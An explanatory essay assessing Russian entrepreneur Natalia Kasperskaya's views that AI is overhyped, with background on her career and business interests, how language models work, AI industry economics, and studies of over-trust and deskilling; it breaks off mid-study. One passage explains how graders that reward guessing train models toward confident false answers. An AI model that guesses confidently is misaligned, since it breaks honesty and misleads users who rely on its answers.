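# Natalia Kasperskaya's scepticism about artificial intelligence

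## Who is Natalia Kasperskaya, and what does one need to know to follow her argument?

Natalia Ivanovna Kasperskaya (born 5 February 1966) is a Russian software entrepreneur. She co-founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, ran it for its first ten years, and is now president of InfoWatch, a group of companies whose software stops organisations' confidential data from leaking. She also chairs a large trade association of Russian software makers.

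In recent years she has become a public critic of the claims made for artificial intelligence (AI). Novosibirsk State University's *Meeting with the president of the group of companies InfoWatch* (2025) records her view that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were greatly overrated and would soon decline. By November 2026 her tone had changed somewhat. According to Lenta.ru's *В России предупредили о серьезных рисках для экономики из-за ИИ* (2026), citing the news agency TASS, she called AI's speed at writing software an "alarming sign" but still doubted that AI companies have a working business model.

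### From Kaspersky Lab to InfoWatch

Kasperskaya graduated in applied mathematics from the Moscow Institute of Electronic Engineering in 1989. According to InfoWatch (2007), she then worked as a research assistant at a design bureau and, from 1994, at the KAMI Information Technologies Center, where she helped manage an antivirus project called AVP. Eugene Kaspersky, her husband at the time, led the programmers. She built the sales network, and yearly revenue passed $1 million in 1997. That year the two of them and two of the programmers founded Kaspersky Lab, with her as chief executive. She has mathematical training, but her career has been in selling and managing security software rather than in machine-learning research.

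Kasperskaya divorced in 1998 but ran Kaspersky Lab for nine more years. InfoWatch began in November 2003 as a Kaspersky Lab subsidiary. In November 2007 she became its chief executive and gained a controlling stake by investing in a new share issue, while Kaspersky Lab kept enough shares to block major decisions. She chaired Kaspersky Lab's board from 2007 and sold her last shares in it in 2011. Press accounts often shorten this history. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjska milionerka uderza w Kreml* (2026), for example, says she left Kaspersky Lab after her divorce and founded InfoWatch. The dates do not fit that account, but it is not wholly wrong, since the company's announcement calls her "one of the originators" of InfoWatch.

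InfoWatch's main product is data leak prevention (DLP) software. It monitors the channels through which information leaves an organisation (email, messengers, uploads, USB drives), checks each transfer against rules describing confidential material, and blocks any that match or alerts a security officer. InfoWatch's *About Company* claims that the company leads this market in Russia and the neighbouring former Soviet states, with more than 400 staff and 3,500 completed projects. IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026), an independent profile, agrees that it dominates the Russian segment. The group also has a product line for industrial systems, ARMA. Kasperskaya spoke about industrial security at a 2023 conference, as she explained in South Ural State University's *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2023).

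### Associations and advisory bodies

Her best-documented outside post is chair of the board of ARPP, the association "Domestic Soft". ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) gives her that title in July 2026. ARPP, which calls itself the Russian Software Products Association in English, dates from 2009 and has more than 300 member companies with a combined turnover of $4.2 billion. It is openly a lobby and offers its members "direct dialogue with the government". IntelliNews describes Kasperskaya as a major lobbyist for the sector, though one without much influence over the state's plans to control the internet.

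InfoWatch's profile also lists her as a member of the digital ministry's expert council on Russian software and head of the information security group in the national Digital Economy programme. A notice from HSE, the Moscow university that now includes her old institute, lists her as head of a department of information security that the university opened with InfoWatch. Both sources are undated, so they are poor evidence that she holds any of these posts today.

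Kasperskaya's most relevant role on AI dates from 2025, when she joined a working group that Senator Vladimir Kozhin had set up at the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament. The group was to draft a law limiting risky uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). By her account, which ComNews took from her Telegram channel, President Vladimir Putin saw the draft on 9 December 2025 and supported it, and the digital ministry then reworked it into a bill that she opposes.

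InfoWatch itself also takes part in AI bodies. It appears with the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex in *Список компаний 2* (2025), a list, apparently of signatories, on the website of the Russian AI ethics code. Padaryan (2025), in *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, names it as a member of a consortium's working group on the secure development of AI.

### What she stands to gain

InfoWatch earns money when organisations worry about where their data goes. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot sends it outside the company, and DLP software is meant to catch such leaks. In November 2026 the group updated its product line, adding more machine learning and better protection against leaks when staff use generative AI, the company told CNews (*Обновление линейки InfoWatch расширяет границы защиты данных*, 2026). A few months earlier, Kommersant's *Уязвимая защита* (2026)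 had set out Kasperskaya's view of the dangers of adopting AI everywhere, including data leaks, fraud and false statements by AI systems.

This interest probably inclines her to emphasise leaks. It is less clear that the same interest inclines her to call AI weak or to want companies to avoid it, since a company that successfully bans chatbots has little need for a product to police their use. InfoWatch benefits most when staff use AI heavily and managers worry about it.

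She also sells a kind of AI. InfoWatch Prediction calculates risks and produces reports on individual employees, according to CNews' *InfoWatch Prediction лучше адаптируется под нужды компании* (2026). In Novosibirsk she had advised using AI that takes over routine work and makes recommendations rather than decisions. Prediction fits that description only if a manager checks a report before acting on it. In the 2010s she also co-owned Nanosemantics, a chatbot developer, with Igor Ashmanov, whom she married in 2001. So it would be odd to say that she profits if AI fails across the board.

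Her interest in domestic software is harder to interpret. ARPP's members sell finished programs and would lose sales if customers could have AI write replacements. As their chair, she nevertheless wondered aloud in November 2026 whether the whole software field might have to close. Because the remark went against her members' interest, it deserves some extra weight as evidence of what she believes, although alarm can also help a lobby that wants protection. The position also gives her reason to prefer Russian products to foreign ones and to resist rules that favour the largest Russian companies over the rest of her membership. Many members would welcome her complaint that the ministry's bill serves Yandex and Sber. But Sber's bank was an InfoWatch customer in 2015, so annoying Sber has not always been clearly in her commercial interest.

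The tightest link between her politics and her business concerns what she calls "trusted AI". The 2025 draft introduced this category on the expectation that FSTEC (the state agency for technical information security), the security service FSB and a research consortium on the safety of AI technologies would do the checking. ComNews lists among the consortium's members the Institute for System Programming, the Academy of Cryptography, the technology centre NTTs TsK and more than ten companies that develop AI. All three named institutions sit with InfoWatch in the working group that Padaryan chairs, so this is very probably the same consortium. If it is, Kasperskaya wants a body that includes her own company to help decide which AI products count as trusted.

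Kasperskaya may be right despite her financial interests, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence, especially on leaks and certification, where her opinions also favour her income.

### Which Kaspersky?

Russian surnames change with gender, so the husband is Kaspersky and the wife Kasperskaya. English texts often drop the feminine ending, as Kaspersky Lab did in *Natalya Kaspersky elected to board of the Russian-German Chamber of Commerce* (2008). InfoWatch's company profile calls her "Natalia Kaspersky", "Natalia Kasperskaya" and "Natalya Kasperskaya".

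Eugene (Yevgeny) Kaspersky is a different person who still runs a different company, Kaspersky Lab. CNews' *«Касперский» разрабатывает телефон с собственной ОС, который «невозможно взломать»* (2026) quotes him as the company's general director. The headline uses the surname alone to mean the company, which is common in the Russian press and also leads to mistakes.

The confusion matters because Kaspersky Lab also issues warnings about AI, and some of them sound like hers. In November 2026 its researchers reported that 97% of Russian companies had run into problems because employees used AI without oversight, a figure CNews published in *Скрытая угроза* (2026). The same month Anna Kulashova, a vice-president of the company, explained in Vedomosti's *Анна Кулашова* (2026) why nobody should fully trust AI agents yet. Kasperskaya may well agree with both, but she has had no stake in Kaspersky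 Lab since 2011 and does not speak for it. A search for "Kaspersky on AI" will return the company's statements mixed with hers, so it is safest to credit her with a statement only where the source names her.

### How a large language model produces text

Most of her criticism concerns large language models, which are a kind of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, often billions of them. A training procedure adjusts these weights using examples, instead of a programmer setting them by hand. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

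1. Software cuts the existing text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers and runs them through many layers of arithmetic, in which each position can draw on the positions before it. The result is a score *s* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of token *i* is e^(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*.
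3. A selection rule picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.
4. The software adds that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the chosen token is one that marks the end.

Suppose the text so far is "Natalia Kasperskaya is the president of". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Invented probability | Likely continuation |
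|---|---|---|
| Info | 0.55 | Watch (0.98) |
| Kaspersky | 0.35 | Lab (0.96) |
| the | 0.07 | various |
| a | 0.03 | various |

If the rule draws at random, the sentence continues with "InfoWatch" in 0.55 × 0.98, or about 54% of cases, and with "Kaspersky Lab" in 0.35 × 0.96, or about 34%. The second version is false but equally grammatical. Developers can make the draw favour likely tokens more strongly by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "Info" to about 0.70 and lowers "Kaspersky" to about 0.28. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but it would give the right answer here only because that answer happens to be the most probable.

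Training sets the values of the weights. The network receives a stretch of real text, computes probabilities for the next token, and incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Info" and the network gave it a probability of 0.55, the penalty is about 0.60; at 0.90 it would have been about 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, but much text is accurate, and predicting it well requires weights that capture many regularities of grammar, fact and argument. The dispute over whether neural networks are "only statistics" is about how much capturing those regularities amounts to.

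### Further training, tools and agents

After this first stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers. Then they have it generate its own answers, which people or other models rate, and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more probable. For mathematics and programming, the rating can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training with these checks has taught models to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now reflect which answers were rated highly as well as what people tend to write.

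Tools add information from outside the weights. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search query. Ordinary software detects the command, runs it and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. If the search in the example returns InfoWatch's profile of its president, the probability of "Info" may jump from 0.55 to 0.99 (also an invented number), because the answer now appears a few lines earlier in the text.

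An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. More steps mean more chances for error. If each step were right 99% of the time and nothing caught the mistakes, a chain of 50 steps would be right only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Real agents do better than this when they can test and correct their work, which is one reason they have advanced so fast in programming, where a failed test shows up at once.

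### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model produces it in the same way as a true statement, so the wording reveals little about whether it is true. Hallucinations are most likely where the training text contained little about a subject or confused two similar things, such as two people named Kaspersky. Today's leading models would rarely make a mistake about a fact as easy to find as who is president of InfoWatch, but errors are more likely with an obscure date or a minor court case.

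Further training can reduce the problem or make it worse. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 35% chance of being right then scores 0.35 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so training on that score pushes the model towards confident guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 points, and admitting ignorance becomes the better policy.

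Search helps fill gaps in what a language model learned in training, but it also passes on errors from the sources it finds. An AI agent that looked up who founded InfoWatch could find Rzeczpospolita's account and wrongly report, in fluent prose and citing a real source, that Kasperskaya set up the company after her divorce.

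## Why does she call AI overhyped, and are neural networks only statistics?

Kasperskaya's view that AI is overhyped has to be pieced together from a few public remarks, most of which are available only in other people's summaries. Hype here means claims about what AI can do, or how much money it can make, that go beyond the evidence.

### Her statements from 2025 to 2026

Her earliest traceable statement on the subject dates from August 2025, when she was in Novosibirsk for Technoprom-2025, a forum on technological development. She toured Novosibirsk State University's research centres, including its Center for Artificial Intelligence, and then spoke to students and staff. According to the university, she considered large language models "greatly overrated" and expected them to enter "a stage of decline and certain disappointment" soon. The quotations come from the university's English summary,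 which is more reliable for her position than for her exact words.

She did not dismiss AI in general, but thought it more useful to work on control systems for unmanned vehicles, the processing of medical test data, and other routine work where AI recommends and people decide. Modern systems for controlling vehicles and processing medical data rely heavily on neural networks, so her complaint in 2025 is unlikely to have been about neural networks in general. Unmanned vehicles also fit poorly with her rule that people decide, since a driverless car has to brake before anyone can approve a recommendation.

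In 2026 she talked more about danger. Her article of 4 June in Kommersant, part of a series on the future of banking, started from the premise that any digitalisation carries risks. She argued that banks are the best-protected part of the economy, but that attackers reach them through their contractors and customers. The dangers she listed, such as leaks and fraud, could all arise even if AI were capable. In July she complained, in BFM.ru's *Касперская: непонятно, зачем нужен закон об ИИ в его нынешнем виде* (2026), that a bill meant to contain the risks of neural networks now merely prescribed their use.

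Kasperskaya made her fullest statement on hype to the news agency TASS, and Lenta.ru reported it on 5 November 2026. She warned that AI was spreading and developing at an unprecedented speed, and that this brought risks for the economy. As an example, she described two people who had used AI to recreate, within a day, software very similar to Microsoft Office and Adobe's programs. She said the AI had not reproduced every function, but the results were of a fairly high standard.

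She called such cases an "alarming sign" and thought that AI could threaten whole industries if the pace continued. "What if we then have to close the software field altogether," she asked, "because, well, artificial intelligence will be writing everything very quickly". Many employees might then lose their jobs in the medium term. However, she thought it too early to discuss such risks, because the results of the companies developing AI were not encouraging. The companies were not showing a viable economic model, "and perhaps they won't".

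### The copied Office and Adobe programs

Lenta.ru does not name the project behind her example, but it was probably ArtCraft. On 8 October 2026, OpenNET's *Клоны программ Adobe, САПР, AI-ускоритель и почтовый клиент, сгенерированные через AI* (2026) described ArtCraft's free copies of seven Adobe programs, written with AI tools. A week later, CNews' *Microsoft под прицелом* (2026) covered ArtCraft's copies of Word, Excel and PowerPoint and credited them to one programmer, Brandon Thomas, who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

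The Photoshop copy differs somewhat from what Kasperskaya described. She spoke of two people and a single day, but more than 70 contributors had joined the project by early October, and its developers hoped to match Adobe's functions within a month.

The CNews headline calls the Office copies indistinguishable from the originals, but Computerra's *Разработчик создал бесплатные аналоги Word, Excel и PowerPoint с помощью ИИ* (2026) describes them as at an early stage. OpenNET gives more detailed figures for the Adobe copies, taken largely from the project's own documents.

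| Adobe program | How much the copy reproduces | What is missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | 3 tools fully, 14 partly | 13 tools; 60 of 133 settings are placeholders |
| Illustrator | 69–75% of capabilities | 3D, raster effects, scripting |
| Premiere | 87% of capabilities; 50–60% ready for real work | Plug-ins, most export formats; slow performance |
| Lightroom | 79% of capabilities; 60–70% ready | Video, HDR, support for some camera brands |
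| Acrobat Pro | About half | The other half |
| After Effects | Nearly all tools in some form | No guarantee that they work correctly |
| InDesign | About half | The other half |

Only 3 of the 30 Photoshop tools were complete, so a professional could not yet have switched. The Premiere figures also show that a program can have 87% of the features and still be little more than half ready for use, so counting functions overstates how complete a copy is. Even so, a small project had produced partial versions of seven Adobe programs at once, while Adobe's large teams had developed the originals over decades. Kasperskaya's description (not every function, but a fairly high standard) was more accurate than the CNews headline.

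AI-written code would not necessarily force the software field to close, because customers of an office suite also pay for support, security updates and someone to hold responsible when a file goes missing, which the code does not supply by itself. But investors have had a similar fear. In *Minus nearly $1 trillion in capitalization in a week*, Fahrutdinov described a sell-off in software shares that followed disappointing company reports and the release of an Anthropic tool for lawyers.

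Her forecast for the technology changed a great deal in a little over a year. In Novosibirsk she expected large language models to decline soon, but by November 2026 she feared that they were improving fast enough to threaten her own industry. She does not seem to have publicly withdrawn the earlier forecast, though the two are hard to reconcile. She still doubts whether AI companies can make money, and now gives this as a reason not to worry about jobs yet.

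That last step is weak because ArtCraft has published its code under licences that let anyone use and change it, so the copies would survive even if every AI company involved went bankrupt. So would language models whose developers have released the weights. A financial collapse would probably slow the arrival of better models and make existing ones more expensive to use, which would protect some programmers for a while but would not bring back the situation before 2025.

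"Overhyped" can mean that AI companies earn too little to justify their valuations, that AI products do less than their sellers promise, or that a statistical system cannot be intelligent. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each requires different evidence.

### Do AI companies earn enough?

Kasperskaya gave no figures in the reported statement, so testing her claim requires a definition of a viable business model. A reasonable one is that customers outside the industry pay an AI company enough to run its models, train the next ones and repay whoever financed the chips and data centres.

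Dario Perkins, an economist at GlobalData.TS Lombard, doubts that outside customers are paying enough. He thinks a considerable part of the AI sector's revenue growth still comes from spending within the sector, according to Lenta.ru's *Предсказана причина завершения ИИ-бума* (2026), which cites Business Insider. For example, if a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker's sales rise without any new customer for AI. *An Efficiency Assessment of the Artificial Intelligence Market* (2025), a study in an HSE journal, compared sales of chips, servers and data-centre infrastructure with revenue from generative AI products. Product revenue was catching up with hardware sales but was still lower.

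By late 2026 much of the concern was about debt. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after recent falls. Lenta.ru's report of Kasperskaya's statement also mentioned one of those falls, a late-October sell-off that hit Intel, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The sell-off is weaker evidence than the borrowing, because share prices move with expectations. Amazon and Alphabet also earn large profits from other businesses and could keep paying for AI long after a smaller developer had run out of money.

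The best argument against Kasperskaya is that AI is quickly getting cheaper to provide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

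Cheaper answers help a developer only if demand grows quickly enough. If competition forces it to pass on all of a 13-fold fall in costs, customers must buy 13 times as much for revenue to stay the same. The developer's debt doesn't shrink either. In a hypothetical case, a company borrows $10 billion at 5% to buy chips that last five years. In the first year it must earn $2 billion to cover the chips' loss of value and $0.5 billion to cover interest, however little each answer costs. But customers rarely keep buying last year's quality. They move to stronger models that cost more, so revenue can grow even as the price of any particular ability falls sharply.

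On balance, her doubt is reasonable for the industry as a whole, and it has support from a central bank, which, unlike her, does not sell security software. "Perhaps they won't" is harder to assess, because no result in the next few years could refute it. Heavy losses would not show that the technology is poor, since many nineteenth-century investors lost their money on railways that kept running.

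### Does AI do less than its sellers promise?

The evidence closest to her Novosibirsk talk supports her. hi-tech.ua's *MIT report dropped AI companies stock prices* summarises a 2025 report that drew on 150 interviews with managers, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 AI projects. Only 5% of the projects brought serious profits, and 95% had no effect on company results. A Russian survey of 50 of the largest organisations, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, had similar results. Between 7% and 10% of generative AI projects had reached full industrial use, according to www1.ru (2026), which cites the newspaper Vedomosti.

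Both findings are easy to overstate. News reports on the Russian one said that companies had postponed or closed nine in ten projects, but the 90% includes pilots that were still running or had been redesigned. Experts estimated that companies had cut short 30–40%. The sample of fifty organisations is also small. An effect on profits is a demanding test for a pilot, which may fail because the system lacked access to the right data or because staff ignored it. These studies therefore measure how well companies use AI, and only indirectly what it can do.

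AI has done far better in mathematics than a forecast of decline would suggest. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that a computer checked line by line, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that any method of solving 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal model had found without human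 input.

AI has had practical results in software too. The same month, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws by using OpenAI and Google models to audit the code, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

These successes are compatible with the failed company pilots because some answers are easier to check than others. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks help developers train models and let users find out with little effort whether an answer works. There is no such check for a sales strategy or a reply to an angry customer, so AI can settle a famous problem in logic without changing a bank's annual profit.

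The "certain disappointment" that Kasperskaya forecast in Novosibirsk did arrive, in corporate pilots and for a time on the stock market, but the decline she forecast did not. Someone who took her advice in August 2025 and turned away from language models would have missed their largest advances so far. She had probably recognised some of this by November 2026, which would explain why the copied programs alarmed her.

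### Are neural networks only statistics?

Kasperskaya has made no traceable statement that neural networks are mere statistics, or that they are mathematics rather than intelligence. The nearest remark is from Eugene Kaspersky, who in *The Artificial 'Artificial Intelligence' Bubble and the Future of Cybersecurity* (September 2016) mocked a preoccupation with an AI that "now only exists in the fantasies of futurologists". The argument that neural networks are only statistics is still worth testing because, if sound, it would justify a far more sweeping scepticism than hers.

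The argument is roughly that developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, which is statistics rather than thought, so the model cannot be intelligent however clever its output looks. The description of the first stage of training is correct. The problem is the assumption that a simple training goal can produce only a simple mechanism.

Training on the text "7,481 × 6,392 = 47,818,552" penalises a network unless it gives the correct answer a high probability. The network could memorise the answers for small numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and only trillions of tokens in the training text, so a network that reliably predicted those answers would have to calculate them in some way. It would still be true that this network predicts the next token, but that description would omit its ability to multiply.

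In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins, David Bau and colleagues (2022) found that a small neural network had built a model of the board game Othello from move statistics and used it to choose its predictions. They had trained the network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probe was right for the great majority of squares. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The network then began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

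The best-known statement of the opposite view, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021), predates ChatGPT. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper concerns other problems, such as energy use and the biases in huge collections of web text. Language models at that time learned almost entirely by continuing human writing. Today's models also go through further training of other kinds, so the 2021 description no longer covers the whole procedure.

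Bender and Alexander Koller had made the philosophical argument more fully a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages sent over it. It does well with small talk. But when one of the islanders writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to advise, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. On this view, meaning is a relation between words and things outside language, so no amount of text can supply it.

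As a prediction about behaviour, this now looks wrong, because current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Its defenders can answer that the training text contained plenty about both, and that useful advice does not prove understanding. That answer is consistent, but it turns the dispute into one about the meaning of "understanding", which no test of performance could settle. It also gives employers and regulators little help in predicting a model's mistakes.

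Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues (2024) gave sceptics a better argument in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, because it can be tested. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys, and the networks learned to produce valid routes almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. Some of the networks also performed much worse when forced to take detours. These networks had learned enough regularities to succeed on ordinary journeys, but had no coherent map to use when the route changed.

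The Othello and taxi networks were tiny compared with a commercial model, so neither experiment shows what Claude or ChatGPT has inside. Together they show that training on prediction can produce either a usable model of the world or a patchwork that looks like one, and that ordinary test scores may not reveal which. The mathematical results of 2026 show that language models do more than repeat what people have written, since nobody had written those proofs. The models could still be relying on a patchwork elsewhere, because a proof checker rejects every incoherent step before anyone relies on it, and most of the work companies want to give AI has no such checker.

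## Is she right that people trust AI too much and lose skills by using it?

Kasperskaya's forecasts for AI have changed, but she still gives much the same practical advice, which is that the system should recommend and a person should check and decide. This works only if people do check and know enough to notice a mistake. Over-trust means accepting output without checking it as much as the system's error rate warrants. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. If both are common, her advice offers less protection than it seems to.

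### What she has warned about

Her June 2026 article for Kommersant covered biometrics (recognising people by face or voice, for example) as well as AI. She praised Russia's digital banking, which she considered better than America's in some respects, but argued that easy access has a downside. Phone scammers ask people for personal data, or tell them to move their money to a "safe" account, and people readily do it. She said this had led to theft on a scale never before seen in history.

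The victims in that example trust a human voice, and the fraud doesn't require AI. The example is still relevant because the bank's defences can work perfectly and the money is still lost once the customer approves the transfer. A bank that relies on staff or customers to catch an AI system's errors is vulnerable in the same way. Twelve days after her article, the Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) announced the regulator's first recommendations on the subject, which single out payment transactions as a high-risk use.

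In July she was more direct about the need to check AI's output. ABN 24's *В России специальности мутируют из-за ИИ* (2026), citing TASS, reports her saying that AI would not replace people completely, because generative models produce inaccurate or wrong results and somebody has to control them. She saw an extra layer of staff forming to manage AI. She also expected no mass job cuts among programmers, though her November remarks reported by Lenta.ru were much less reassuring.

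She has said much less about deskilling. None of her better-documented statements from 2025 and 2026 claims outright that AI makes programmers, pupils or the public less skilled. Other Russians have come closer. Two education scholars, Elena Kazakova and Yaroslav Kuzminov, called for a culture of critical attitudes to AI's answers in *Мы должны воспитать культуру критического отношения к ответам искусственного интеллекта* (2025). Izvestia's *Эксперты назвали причину опасений родителей по поводу использования ИИ в учебе* (2026) reports a survey by the pollster VTsIOM, which measured worry rather than harm. About 46% of Russians were unwilling to let children use AI for schoolwork, and another 30% would allow it only in some subjects.

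### Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

If a system is right 98% of the time and a company uses 1,000 of its answers without checking them, about 20 will be wrong. Few users would guess this from experience, since about two in three will see no mistake in their first 20 answers (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, if errors are independent).

As AI becomes more accurate, checking its answers also takes more time for each error found. If checking an answer takes two minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 33 hours, however many are wrong.

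| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 answers | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 98% | 20 | 100 minutes |
| 99.8% | 2 | About 17 hours |

So a user who stops checking may be making a reasonable choice. If the AI is right 98% of the time, skipping the check makes sense when a typical mistake takes half an hour to fix, but it is over-trust when a typical mistake sends a customer's savings to the wrong account. Both cases feel the same to the user, who has just seen a long run of correct answers.

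People who do keep checking for errors also miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Reading a contract is a different task, but if the 16% carried over, a 90% accurate system with a diligent checker would leave 16 errors in 1,000 answers, compared with 20 for the 98% accurate system with no checker.

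A single accuracy figure can also mislead. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but the same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The two scores would have been nearly equal if the models had always failed on the same few questions, so much of the failure was intermittent. Most users would therefore overestimate how likely a model that answers a question correctly once is to get it, or a close variant, right again.

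Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The exam probably overstates how often leading models fail at ordinary office questions, because its questions are based on known failures. But it supports Kasperskaya's July point over the view that the best models no longer need supervision.

### Do people trust it too much?

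*ИИ дает быстрый ответ, но забирает у нас одну важную привычку* (Hi-News.ru, 2026) describes an experiment that strongly supports her. Valerio Capraro and his colleagues asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult a language model, which the researchers had chosen because it usually got such questions wrong.

Without AI, participants said "I don't know" 44% of the time and had an accuracy of 27%. With AI, they said it only 3% of the time and their accuracy fell to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. A small payment for correct answers did not restore their caution. Hi-News.ru also mentions earlier work from the Wharton business school in which participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers in 80% of cases, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

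Testing people with a deliberately bad model can show that they copy answers without judging them, but the results are a poor guide to the harm in daily life, where chatbots are right far more often. The participants may have followed habits that serve them well elsewhere.

With better models, people can also trust AI too little. SecurityLab's *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ* (2026) describes American researchers' analysis of ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and ethics. They first answered alone, then consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and could change their answers. With the AI's help, the share of correct answers rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The researchers calculated that participants gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

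GPT-4o alone answered 88.4% of the questions correctly, but people working with it got only 85.1%. If they had judged better when to trust it, they would have scored an estimated 2.6 percentage points higher, at 87.7%, which is still slightly below the model alone. This is a problem for Kasperskaya's advice, because the person with the final say made the result slightly worse. A checker who knows less than the system will sometimes overrule a correct answer. Both models are now old, and the gap between a current model and an ordinary person on such questions is probably wider.

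ChatBench used multiple-choice questions, so its results are weak evidence about long documents or the work of AI agents. Its participants, unlike those in the other experiment, also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. This may matter because someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, but also takes some pride in it.

The same researchers modelled a subtler form of over-trust. For example, a doctor suspects a fracture on an X-ray, and an AI system reports one based on the same signs. The doctor feels twice as sure, although the agreement adds little new evidence. They did not find that ChatBench participants ignored this overlap completely, and they hope to study radiologists next.

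Kasperskaya is right that people often fail to check AI output, but saying they trust AI too much is too simple. They seem to be bad at judging how much to trust a particular system, so they follow poor ones and second-guess good ones. More warnings about AI in general would help with the first mistake but make the second worse. Users need error rates for their own kind of task, which few companies measure.

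### Skills that people never acquire

People who lose a skill can probably recover much of it with practice, but those who never learned it may not realise that anything is missing. The best controlled experiments concern this second group.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the language Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All had to complete small programs with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the programs only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

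Scores seem to have depended a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts tended to score well, while those who had it write everything mostly scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The study is small and measures learning over about an hour. It came from Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

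In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues report a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Each class practised mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that had teachers' solutions to the problems and instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

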